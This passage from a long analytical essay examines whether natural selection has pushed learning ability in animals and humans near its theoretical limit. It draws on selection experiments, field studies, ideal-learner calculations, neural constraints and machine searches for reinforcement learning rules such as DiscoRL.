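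The wild flies must already have carried most of the genetic variants behind such a fast response, because useful new mutations would have been too rare in such small populations. Natural selection could therefore have improved learning in the wild but had not. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* gives three reasons why a trait may stay at a moderate level: selection does not favour more of it, suitable genetic variation is missing, or the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The experiment rules out the second reason for this kind of learning. The weak larvae support the third, but nobody has measured the benefit of faster learning to wild flies, so it could be small.

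Better learning does not always harm other animals this much. In *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, researchers selected females that remembered whether they had found hosts on a yellow or a blue background. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that learning improved within ten generations in all four selected lines. *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss of lifespan, egg production or body size in these wasps. However, their learning declined gradually once selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that the other measurements did not detect.

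Selection does not always improve learning. Kawecki mentions a failed attempt to select flies for avoiding a smell linked with mechanical shock. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports another failure in flies, although the same selection changed how the flies climbed. Populations may lack useful variation for some tasks, or the tests may be too noisy to identify the best learners.

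Learning ability can also decline when selection on it weakens. Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, so the males no longer had to compete for females. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning, according to The New York Times (2014). Competition for mates had evidently helped maintain their learning ability, which links that ability fairly directly to reproduction.

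### Larger brains and prepared minds

Brain size responds to selection about as readily. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body length. As *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes, they started with three groups of 75 pairs and created one large-brained and one small-brained line from each. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest relative brain sizes.

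After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 per cent, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation, the difference was 15.4 per cent, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 per cent more neurons.

The effect of the extra brain tissue on learning is less certain. Large-brained females outperformed small-brained ones in a test of number learning. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better cognition, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended the interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In a later test of 96 females, in which the rewarded choice changed repeatedly, brain size did not predict the fish's learning strategies (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning*).

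The effects on fitness were also mixed. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better than small-brained females, but found no such difference in males. Large-brained guppies also tended to have fewer offspring. The experiment shows that brain size can change quickly, but it is weaker evidence about general learning ability than the fly experiment, which selected for learning itself.

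Selection can also change what an animal learns most easily. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens argued that this preparedness should depend on how often a signal correctly predicts what follows. They kept fruit flies for dozens of generations in environments where either smell or colour was the more reliable guide to a bitter taste. According to UMSL (2014), Dunlap's university, some populations evolved to learn about smells better than colours and others did the opposite, as the theory had predicted.

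Selection can evidently improve some kinds of learning without improving others. Mery and Kawecki's flies improved at several tasks after selection on one, so the tasks share some mechanisms, but in Dunlap and Stephens's flies selection adjusted parts of learning separately. Where the same few signals always matter, selection may favour an animal that learns those signals quickly over one that learns everything moderately well.

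### Learning and survival in the wild

Field biologists test how well wild animals learn, then record how long the animals live or how many young they raise. Mountain chickadees provide the clearest case. They hide food in autumn and depend on finding it in winter, when snow covers much of their food supply. Researchers test their spatial memory with groups of feeders. Each bird can open only one feeder in a group, and the researchers count its visits to the wrong ones.

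*The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that chickadees with better spatial memory are more likely to survive the winter. Their spatial memory is highly heritable, and it differs between populations with mild and harsh winters. The difference seems to be genetic, because it remains when researchers raise young from both populations under the same conditions. But remembering where they hid food is a specific skill, so these findings provide little evidence about selection on general learning ability.

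The table lists this and other cases. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 mice in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, and Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023) tested 198 mouse lemurs in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*. Most of the others come from the review by Sol and colleagues.

| Animal | What the tests measured | Link with survival or reproduction |
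|---|---|---|
| Mountain chickadee | Spatial memory | Better memory, better winter survival |
| Australian magpie | Combined score on four tests | Higher score, more offspring |
| Grey mouse lemur | Performance on four tests | Better performance, longer survival |
| African striped mouse | Problem-solving and self-control | Better performance, longer survival |
| Great tit | Solving a problem to get food | Larger clutches, but more deserted nests |
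| Toutouwai (New Zealand robin) | Spatial memory in males | More young per nest, but not per season |
| Pheasant | Reversing a learned association | Slower birds survived longer |

The magpie study comes closest to showing a link between general ability and fitness, but Sol and colleagues report no significant heritable variation in the birds' learning, and selection cannot improve a trait whose variation is not inherited. Among the striped mice, certain abilities predicted survival, but a combined score for general intelligence did not. Among the mouse lemurs, good performers lived longer, but so did bold explorers, who tended to do worse on the tests. If both types do well, selection pushes learning less consistently in one direction.

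Better learning did not help the pheasants survive. Researchers trained chicks to choose one of two options for food, then switched the rewarded option and released the birds into the wild. *The quick are the dead* found that the chicks slowest to change their choice survived longest. Sol and colleagues suggest one explanation, that strong first associations might help a bird in unfamiliar surroundings but be harder to undo. If so, the birds that survived longest were better at initial learning but worse at relearning.

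Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, collected 45 studies of 26 species. They decided that the data could not support the meta-analysis they had planned, so they counted results instead. Of 211 tested links between cognition and fitness, 149 (71 per cent) were not statistically significant, 48 were significantly positive and 14 were significantly negative. More than two-thirds of the significant links held only under certain conditions, such as in one sex.

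Even this count may be too favourable. Larger studies were less likely to find a link, which suggests that small studies with striking results are easier to publish. None of the 45 studies was preregistered, so researchers could have searched their data for a subgroup that showed an effect. But most of the studies measured only a single breeding season or a short period of survival, so they could easily have missed a benefit spread over a lifetime.

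Broad abilities such as problem-solving were more likely than specific ones to show a link with fitness. This gives some support to the idea that selection acts on general ability, but we would also expect it if a broad test combines many specific abilities, any of which might matter for fitness. Only 17 of the 211 links involved a combined measure of general cognition, which is too few to show whether it predicts fitness better than the other measures.

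A non-significant result is weak evidence that selection is absent. Suppose that good learners have a 51 per cent chance of surviving and poor learners 50 per cent. A study would need about 39,000 animals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 100 per group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points. Yet in a population with an effective size of ten thousand, selection begins to overcome drift when the advantage is only 0.005 per cent. Field studies can therefore rule out very strong selection on learning, but they can miss selection that is strong enough to shape it over thousands of generations.

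### Is learning one trait?

Selection can act on general learning ability only if animals that learn one thing well tend to learn others well too. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single score for general intelligence, called g. In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for g in other animals and concluded that it exists at least in rodents and primates. In 2003, in one of the best-known studies, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their performance.

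In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues were more sceptical. They combined 555 correlations between cognitive tests in animals and found an average of 0.185, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also warned that the usual method of extracting a single factor can make general intelligence look stronger than it is.

The two results disagree less than they seem to. If n tests all correlate with each other at r, a single factor accounts for a share

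(1 + (n − 1) × r)/n

of the variation. With five tests and a correlation of 0.185, this share is 35 per cent, close to the 38 per cent in mice. Even if the five tests had nothing in common, the share would be 20 per cent. A factor that "explains" more than a third of the variation is therefore compatible with weak correlations, and the dispute is partly about which number to emphasise.

Measurement problems bias the correlation between abilities in both directions. Animals perform inconsistently, which lowers the observed correlation. If two tests of the same ability in the same animal correlate at only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 between different abilities would correspond to a true one of 0.37. But a hungry or fearless animal may do well on every test without being a better learner, which raises the observed correlation.

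Genetic correlations matter more for evolution than similarities in performance. In pheasants, the ability to learn which of two options brings a reward and the ability to suppress an impulse are both moderately heritable, but Sol and colleagues describe only a weak genetic correlation between them. The connection was stronger in the selected flies, where selection on one task improved performance on another. Learning is probably a group of abilities that share some of their mechanisms.

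### Why the human brain grew

The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about four million years. The obvious explanation is that more intelligent individuals had more surviving children, but even weak selection could have produced a change this large. With 25 years per generation, four million years is 160,000 generations, so brains grew by an average of about 0.0007 per cent per generation. People's brain sizes have a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of the average. If half of this variation was inherited, this growth required people one standard deviation above average to have only about 0.014 per cent more children than average.

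Selection was probably stronger at some times and weaker or reversed at others. The calculation gives only the net effect, but it shows that a dramatic change in fossils is compatible with very weak average selection.

Mauricio González-Forero (2024) questioned whether selection acted directly on brain size. He modeled how a growing female divides her energy among her brain, her ovarian follicles (from which eggs develop), and the rest of her body. In the model, brain tissue lets her acquire and keep skills, which help her obtain more energy. Her number of offspring depends directly on her follicles, not on her brain.

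The model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species. In it, brains grew because they had become genetically correlated with follicles that mature late in development, so selection for more follicles enlarged brains too. This correlation arose only when food was difficult to obtain and learning kept bringing substantial returns even to individuals who already had many skills, as it might when people can draw on knowledge built up over generations.

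One objection is that "direct selection" here means only Lande's selection gradient, which holds all other traits constant, including the number of follicles. In the model, the number of offspring depends only on follicles, so direct selection on the brain is zero by construction. Yet the result requires skills that help to obtain energy, and energy builds follicles. A biologist who compared females could still find that the more skilled ones had more offspring. The model is better evidence that brains affected reproduction indirectly than that intelligence was useless.

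The model's match with fossils is also not decisive, because models with different assumptions might fit them as well. In 2018, González-Forero and Andy Gardner used an earlier version of the model to infer which challenges would produce a human-sized brain. The best fit was 60 per cent ecological challenges such as finding food, 30 per cent cooperation and 10 per cent competition between groups. These percentages depend on assumptions about how skills turn into energy, which nobody can measure in extinct species.

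Brain size is also a poor guide to individual differences in ability. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined studies of living people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means that volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Evolution could have improved human learning through changes in wiring, chemistry or the length of childhood that leave no trace in a skull.

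### Evidence from ancient DNA

Ancient DNA lets researchers track how the frequency of gene variants changed over time. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the genomes of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with those of 6,510 people alive today. They looked for variants whose frequency had changed more consistently than drift and migration could explain.

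Akbari and colleagues also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait. Each variant's weight comes from its association with the trait in people today. They found signs of selection for combinations of variants that are now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more years of schooling and higher household income.

The traits that selection favoured are hard to identify. Schools and intelligence tests did not exist for most of this period, and the same variants affect other traits, such as health or personality, that might have mattered more. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past.

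The scores also capture more than inherited ability. Parents give their children an environment as well as genes, so a variant can appear to affect schooling because it is common in families that value education. In 2022, Laurence Howe and colleagues compared siblings, who share a family background, and found that the genetic associations shrank by nearly half for schooling and by about a fifth for cognitive test scores.

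Hidden differences in ancestry can create false signs of selection. Several studies had reported that selection made northern Europeans taller, but in 2019 two teams found that most of the evidence disappeared when they used associations between genetic variants and height from a more uniform group of people. Akbari and colleagues' method accounts for ancestry when it tests for changes over time. This reduces the problem but may not remove it from the weights in the scores.

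Even if the inferred selection is real, it has not always gone in the same direction. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that the average genetic score for education had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people with higher scores had fewer children. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* notes that intelligence is associated with better health and survival in people today, but not necessarily with more offspring. The 14,000-year period also spans only about 500 generations. Human learning ability had already evolved before it began, so ancient DNA from the period can show at most how selection later adjusted that ability.

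### Strength, directness and a single task

Selection on learning has probably been strong in some species at some times, but the evidence does not show that it was strong throughout. The fly experiment shows that better learning can raise fitness by 15 per cent when every generation faces the same kind of problem, and wild chickadees seem to face such a problem each winter. For most animals, field studies rule out only very large effects of learning on fitness. Wild flies also have heritable variation in learning that selection has not used, which suggests that the benefits of faster learning often do not outweigh its disadvantages. Learning would then be limited by this trade-off rather than by a drift barrier, and it could be well below what brains could physically achieve.

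**Directness.** Learning affects reproduction only through behaviour, and usually through several further steps. An animal has to meet a problem that experience can solve, learn the solution, live long enough to use it and turn the gain into offspring. As in the earlier chain from a faster enzyme to more descendants, each weak link reduces the overall elasticity. Some kinds of learning, such as remembering where to lay eggs or find hidden food, have much shorter paths to reproduction, and selection should shape these most precisely. General learning ability affects reproduction through many long paths. Their effects add up, so selection on it may still have been strong overall, but because the paths are indirect, that selection depends heavily on the animal's surroundings.

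General learning ability meets the single-task requirement least well, since by definition it serves many tasks. Some of these tasks favour the same improvements, as when the selected flies learned better about both bitter food and dangerous smells. Others conflict, and pheasants may face a trade-off between learning an association well and giving it up quickly. In at least some species, learning also competes with growth, lifespan and reproduction for energy. In the beak model, a trait with many tasks can still come near its limit at the task that dominates fitness, but no single task is known to dominate general learning. If none does, selection would favour the mixture of abilities that suited an animal's way of life. That mixture could be an excellent compromise and still leave room for improvement at almost any one task.

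## What limits learning, and could evolution have reached that limit?

To measure how close evolution has brought learning to its limit, a biologist would have to know how well the best possible learner could do. Statistics gives part of the answer, because chance limits what any learner can conclude from a given amount of experience.

### An ideal learner

Suppose an option pays off with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, and the two are equally likely beforehand. A learner tries the option a fixed number of times and then judges which probability is the true one. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5, so the odds become

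odds = 1.5^(wins − losses).

The best strategy is therefore to choose 0.6 if there were more wins than losses. If the true probability is 0.6, the number of wins in n trials exceeds half by 0.1 × n on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.24 × n). Wins outnumber losses 95 per cent of the time when this average excess equals 1.645 standard deviations:

0.1 × n = 1.645 × √(0.24 × n), and therefore n ≈ 65.

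No brain or computer can reach 95 per cent accuracy with a smaller fixed number of trials. If the two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, even an ideal learner would need about 270 trials, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose that, before the first trial, the odds are 9 to 1 that an option pays off with probability 0.6 rather than 0.4. The ideal learner then chooses 0.4 only if losses outnumber wins by at least six, and its average accuracy reaches 95 per cent after about 40 trials. At that point, it is right 98 per cent of the time when the true probability is 0.6, but only 69 per cent of the time when it is 0.4.

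The limit also depends on the rules of the task. A learner allowed to stop as soon as it is 95 per cent sure needs only about 37 trials on average when the two probabilities are equally likely beforehand. With prior odds of 9 to 1, it can stop once it has two more wins than losses.

A limit on general learning exists only relative to a range of tasks and some prior knowledge about them. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learning method beats any other on unseen cases when averaged over all logically possible tasks. If every sequence of wins and losses is equally likely, for example, past wins don't help predict the next trial. Learning works because real environments have regularities and a good learner's expectations match them.

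The limit also depends on how much computing the learner can do. In the example, the ideal learner only has to count. But if any of 30 conditions could affect whether a food is safe, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of relevant conditions. If each meal could reveal one bit of information, 30 meals might in principle be enough to identify the right combination, but a learner that tracked every possibility would have to update about a billion probabilities after each meal. A learner with less computing power must ignore most of them and will usually need more experience.

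### People and animals against the ideal

Psychologists often compare people with an ideal observer that has equally noisy senses. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, asked people to judge the size of a disk held edge-on between thumb and index finger, without looking. The distance between the fingers indicates the size, and so does the dent that the curved edge makes in each fingertip. The best estimate gives each cue a weight of 1/σ², where σ is the cue's typical error, and the error of the combined estimate is

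1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²).

If the three errors are 3, 6 and 7 millimetres, the combined error is 2.5 millimetres. Using only the best cue gives an error of 3 millimetres, and averaging all three cues equally gives 3.2.

In two experiments with round disks, the ideal weighting was the best match for 8 of 12 people in one and 8 of 11 in the other. This is weak evidence, because in Allen and Goldreich's simulations, 52 per cent of subjects who relied on their best cue alone were also classified as ideal. A third experiment included disks that were not round, so the fingertips and the finger spacing indicated different sizes. This reduced the misclassification rate to 16 per cent in simulations, and the ideal weighting was the best match for 10 of the 11 people tested.

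People do less well at judging weight. Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025), in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, had 30 people judge jars of sand by looking at them, holding them, or both. Doing both made most people's judgements more precise, but not as precise as ideal weighting of the two cues would have.

Kristiansen and colleagues then replaced the visible sand with an unfamiliar cue, printed lines whose angle indicated the weight. After about an hour of training, another 30 people showed no overall benefit from having both cues. Six more people trained for 12 hours. Only two benefited afterwards, and one of those had already benefited before training. A benefit would have been hard to detect, because the trained subjects had become much better at reading the lines than at feeling the weight. Given the average difference between their two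 errors, even ideal weighting would have reduced the error by only about 12 per cent.

Reaching movements test how well people learn from errors. Someone who misses a target to the left should aim further right next time, but not by the full distance if part of the miss was random. The ideal share of the error to correct is

share = U/(U + V),

where U is the person's uncertainty about where the planned movement will land and V is the random variation in the movement and the feedback, both measured as variances. If U is nine times V on the first attempt, the ideal correction is 90 per cent. If practice reduces U until it equals V, the ideal correction falls to 50 per cent.

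*How Does Our Motor System Determine Its Learning Rate?* (van Beers, 2012) reports experiments in which people reached 30 times towards each of 24 targets without seeing their hand. They corrected a larger share of their errors when the feedback was more reliable, as an ideal learner would. But they corrected early errors more slowly than an ideal learner, even though they were least certain then. A simple model explained the results by assuming that people correct the same share of their error after every movement under a given type of feedback.

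Differences between people in how much they learn match the ideal only loosely. *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related* reports a correlation of 0.54 between the share of an error that each of 69 people corrected and the ideal share for that person, so the ideal accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation. In freer, three-dimensional reaching, *Statistical determinants of visuomotor adaptation along different dimensions during naturalistic 3D reaches* found that learning followed the ideal across experimental conditions, but not from one person to another within a condition. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation of motor uncertainty* describes earlier work in which people practised a task for nine days and still did not come close to the best performance.

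When the right answer keeps changing, old evidence gradually loses its value. Piet, El Hady and Brody (2018), in *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*, found that rats discounted old evidence at the best possible rate, given the noise in their senses. In earlier experiments, people also discounted old evidence, but seemed to do so at the wrong rate.

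Performance falls short more clearly when there are more than two possibilities. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) showed 32 people 49 coloured circles for half a second, 16 in one colour and 11 in each of three others. They used people's choices among all four colours to estimate how much information their senses had picked up. They then had people choose between the most common colour and one other, after the circles had disappeared. People were right 78 per cent of the time, although the sensory information would have allowed 84.2 per cent. With six symbols instead, the figures were 71.6 and 77.5 per cent. The results suggest that people kept track of the most likely answer and lost most of the information about the others.

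Such losses may arise in later stages of thought. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) propose that people allow for noise in their senses but not for the noise they add when they combine several pieces of information. *Noise in Cognition* describes an experiment in which people combined uncertain clues. Random errors in their mental calculations built up with each clue and explained almost all of the difference between their performance and the ideal.

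### From small tasks to open-ended ones

Most of these experiments measure how well people use knowledge they already have. Adults have handled objects for years, so their skill at judging a disk by touch shows little about how efficiently they learned it. The printed lines on the jars were a better test of new learning, and most people did poorly with them.

Researchers also choose small tasks because they can calculate how well an ideal learner would do on them. They specify the possible answers, the relevant evidence and what counts as success. Someone starting a new trade or investigating an unknown disease has to work out all three, and nobody can calculate how fast an ideal learner would do that. A person can do well with two or three known cues and still be poor at judging which of a billion combinations of conditions to consider first.

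Comparing people with an ideal learner can also make them look worse than they are. Acuña and Schrater (2010), in *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that researchers often use an ideal that already knows how the task produces rewards. When Acuña and Schrater used an ideal learner that also had to discover this, many of people's apparent mistakes turned out to be sensible.

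Similarly, *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* finds that people choosing between two options behave as if the payoffs might change, even when they stay constant. Suppose a learner in the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives each trial 5 per cent less weight than the one after it. Its accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent, because it would in effect remember only about 39 trials. Discounting older trials is a flaw in a laboratory where payoffs stay constant, but it would be an advantage if they often changed.

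Prior knowledge makes human learning in open-ended settings especially hard to judge. In a 2018 study by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people took about two minutes to finish a simple video game with ladders, keys and spikes. When the researchers changed the graphics so that objects no longer looked or behaved like familiar things, people needed about 20 minutes. Much of their apparent sample efficiency in the original game came from what they had learned before playing it. Prior knowledge also inflates people's apparent sample efficiency in comparisons with AI systems that start a game knowing nothing.

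### Limits of the tissue

The bounds so far resemble the noise limits of sensors, since they come from chance in the evidence. Brains also have limits set by their materials. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) lists several limits, including slow signals, connections that change using only local information, a short life and the slowness of language. Only some of these restrict the learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the brain's connections.

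In his essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes imagines engineers running the brain's learning rule on computer chips. Given the same data as a brain, the system should learn about as much from each experience. Faster chips would shorten the learning time but would not by themselves reduce the amount of experience needed.

| Constraint | What it mainly limits | Effect on the learning rule |
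|---|---|---|
| Slow signals | Speed | Excludes rules that need long chains of calculation |
| Local changes to connections | Learning rule | Excludes rules that need exact information from distant parts of the brain |
| No sharing of connection strengths | Learning rule | The same lesson may have to be learned in several places |
| Energy | Speed and memory | Favours rules that need little activity |
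| Skull size | Memory | Little direct effect |
| Short life | Experience | None |
| Knowledge that cannot be copied | Experience | None |

Slow signals limit which learning rules a brain can use, as well as how fast it learns. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so a brain can carry out only about a hundred steps in a row in half a second, although it can do many things at once. Byrnes estimates that chips are about ten million times faster. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but many slow processors can't run a long sequence of steps as quickly as a fast one. Chips can therefore use some methods that brains can't.

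The most direct restriction on the learning rule is that each connection can change using only information available locally. Most artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all to reduce it. Doing this exactly requires sending the error signal backwards through connections of the same strength as the forward ones, but most connections between neurons carry signals in only one direction. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several alternatives that were more brain-like and found that they did much worse than backpropagation at recognising objects in a large collection of photographs.

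The gap narrowed in 2019, when Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on the same kind of test by letting separate backward connections learn the strengths of the forward ones. In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues described a rule using local information that learned faster than backpropagation in simulations of some situations animals face, such as having few examples to learn from. Local rules may therefore be less of a handicap than they seem, though nobody knows which rule the brain uses.

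Brains also cannot use one set of connection strengths in several places. An artificial network can apply a single detector with 100 connections at 1,000 positions in an image, and whatever it learns at one position immediately applies to the rest. In the visual system, neurons at different positions each have their own connections, so covering the same 1,000 positions would take 100,000 connections. Eye movements help by bringing the same object to many positions, but learning this way takes more experience.

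Skull size and energy limit how many connections a brain can have, but total storage does not seem to be the tightest limit on learning. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's brain that each could store about 4.7 bits. If human synapses store as much, the roughly 100 trillion in a human brain could hold about 500 trillion bits, or 500,000 bits for each of the roughly billion seconds in 30 years. The real capacity is probably lower, because many synapses may store the same information and others serve purposes besides memory.

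Each person also has to start learning almost from scratch. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in languages as different as Japanese and English. At that rate, transmitting 500 trillion bits would take about 400,000 years. Teachers pass on only a small, well-chosen part of what their brains have learned, whereas engineers can copy everything an artificial network has learned to any number of machines. This could give AI an enormous advantage even if the brain's learning rule were the best possible.

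### The case that evolution could reach a good rule

Evolution has probably had more than 500 million years to improve the basic machinery of learning. Sea slugs, fruit flies and mice all use the signalling molecule cyclic AMP and the protein CREB to form lasting memories, so their common ancestor probably had much of the same machinery. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets. Computer scientists had already developed a learning method that uses the same kind of signal. Because evolution and engineers reached similar solutions separately, the solution is more likely to be a good one.

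A learning rule may also have few parts to adjust. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that a connection between neurons from a rat's brain grew stronger if the sending neuron fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fired just after. Mutations that alter the amount or speed of the proteins involved could plausibly lengthen this window slightly or change the strength of its effect. Selection would then have to tune perhaps dozens of quantities, while experience set the strengths of the trillions of individual connections.

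The human brain is some evidence that the same design has worked at many sizes. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in it, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. If human abilities came mainly from having more of an old design, evolution had far longer to improve the learning rule than the few million years since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the neuron count does not prove that the rule stayed the same, because counting neurons would not reveal changes in wiring or chemistry.

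Simple genetic changes can improve learning. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps strengthen connections between neurons. The mice learned and remembered better in several tests. In 2001, Feng Wei and colleagues found that such mice also responded more strongly to lasting pain. The improvement seems to have come with a drawback, as in the fruit flies selected for faster learning.

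### The case against

Small adjustments can perfect a learning rule without reaching a better rule of a different kind. If the best rules need shared connection strengths or long, exact calculations, tuning will not produce them in neurons. The brain's rule could then be at a local peak in the fitness landscape, like the compound eye, while engineers build a better rule.

Like rubisco, a learning rule may also become harder to replace as more comes to depend on it. The same receptors and signalling molecules change connections in circuits that control movement, fear, appetite and memory. A mutation that improves one of these circuits can disrupt the others, which evolved to work with the old rule.

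Gene duplication partly gets around this, because one copy can change while the other keeps its old function. Human ancestors acquired such a copy, SRGAP2C, a few million years ago. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues put it into mice, which developed more connections within the cortex and became better at learning to distinguish textures. The result weakens the claim that old circuits cannot change, but it also suggests that hundreds of millions of years of evolution had not brought ordinary mice to the limit of learning in that task.

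Time is a stronger objection for abilities that only humans have. A variant that raises fitness by 1 per cent needs about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years at 25 years per generation, to spread from a single copy through a population of 10,000. Our species is about 300,000 years old, long enough for only about six such changes in succession, although many others could spread at the same time. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. People read and do algebra with brains that evolved for other purposes, so there is little reason to expect anyone to be near a limit at either.

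### What the size of the genome limits

The human genome could hold six billion bits, but Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection preserves only about 8 per cent of it, or roughly 500 million bits. Forethought uses a ceiling of about a billion bits for the brain's learning algorithm. Either number is far too small to list the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Genes must therefore specify general instructions for growing and adjusting a brain, and most of its detailed knowledge must come from experience.

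The size of the genome does not limit how much a brain can learn, because that information comes from the environment. It also only weakly limits how good the learning rule can be. A programmer can write backpropagation in a few thousand characters, or tens of thousands of bits, so even a much more complicated rule would easily fit in a genome. Genome size would seriously restrict learning only if the best learner needed a very long list of built-in facts or special procedures. AI developers can supply such a list, since their programs can be far larger than a genome.

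### Machines that search for learning rules

Computers can also search for better learning rules in small steps. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Human experts usually design the rule that turns those rewards into changes in the agent's behaviour. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that a computer found by practising on very simple tasks. The rule also worked, though not outstandingly, on Atari video games that were not used in the search.

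Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger search in *disco rl*, published in *Nature*. Their rule is itself a neural network, and its settings start out random, so at first agents that use it learn nothing useful. Many agents learn by this rule, each in its own environment. The computer calculates how a small change to each setting would have affected the agents' performance, shifts all the settings slightly in the direction of improvement, and repeats.

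The resulting rules, called DiscoRL, matched or outperformed the best human-designed ones on several standard tests. The search produced one version, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, from 103 environments. Disco57 also worked in unfamiliar types of game. The rules improved as the search included more varied and complex environments. This improvement suggests that the search had not reached a limit, and it fits the idea that the best rule depends on the range of tasks.

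A smaller test in November 2026 was less favourable. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a method whose best-known form was published by human researchers in 2015. The table gives average scores after four million learning steps, and higher is better.

| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
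| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

DQN won on four of the six tasks. The comparison put Disco103 at a disadvantage, because Gaspard used small networks that read a few numbers or the game's memory, whereas the search had used larger networks that learned from images. Each method also had only five agents per task, and their scores varied widely. Still, the comparison shows that a rule can be excellent across one range of tasks but mediocre just outside it.

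Gaspard also ran a new search in 16 randomly generated environments. The resulting rule beat the untrained rule on all 26 games in the study, including the six in the table, but scored below DQN on those six. The search used only about 225 million steps, while Disco57 took about 34 billion to reach its best version, so we can't infer much from this result about how good a rule random environments could produce.

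An agent's learning is also harder to judge when other agents are learning around it. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained pairs of agents to work together. In a short navigation task, a team using the learning rule Disco103 improved by 1.07 points, but the Disco103 agent did 0.12 points worse than before when paired with its partner's original, untrained version. Much of the team's apparent progress therefore came from the partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard human-designed method that had initially been ahead, so the ranking of two learning rules can depend on how long the agents learn.

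Some searches look more like natural selection. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps several populations of candidate rules and uses language models to propose variations. It encourages unfamiliar solutions by forbidding several standard components, including the kind of prediction error that dopamine neurons appear to signal. The variation is still not blind, because the language models were trained on text about existing algorithms.

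DiscoRL's search differs from evolution even more. It calculates a useful direction in which to change every number in the rule at once, while mutations arise without regard to their effects. By Fisher's geometry, a random change to a rule with a million numbers typically moves only about a thousandth of its length in the best direction. Evolution makes up for some of this through the number of lives it involves, since a population of 10,000 animals produces ten billion lives in a million generations. But selection acts on each animal's number of offspring, which depends on much besides learning.

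The machine results are therefore good evidence that gradual improvement can lead from a useless learning rule to one that rivals those people designed over decades, but weaker evidence that neurons could follow a similar route. DiscoRL's rule did not have to work through proteins and synapses, and its early agents could fail at everything without ending the search, whereas every ancestor of a living animal had to learn well enough to reproduce.

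## The argument from evolved optima to a near-optimal brain

If evolution had already found a learning rule close to the best possible, computers searching for better rules would have little left to discover. One argument for this view starts from other evolved traits:

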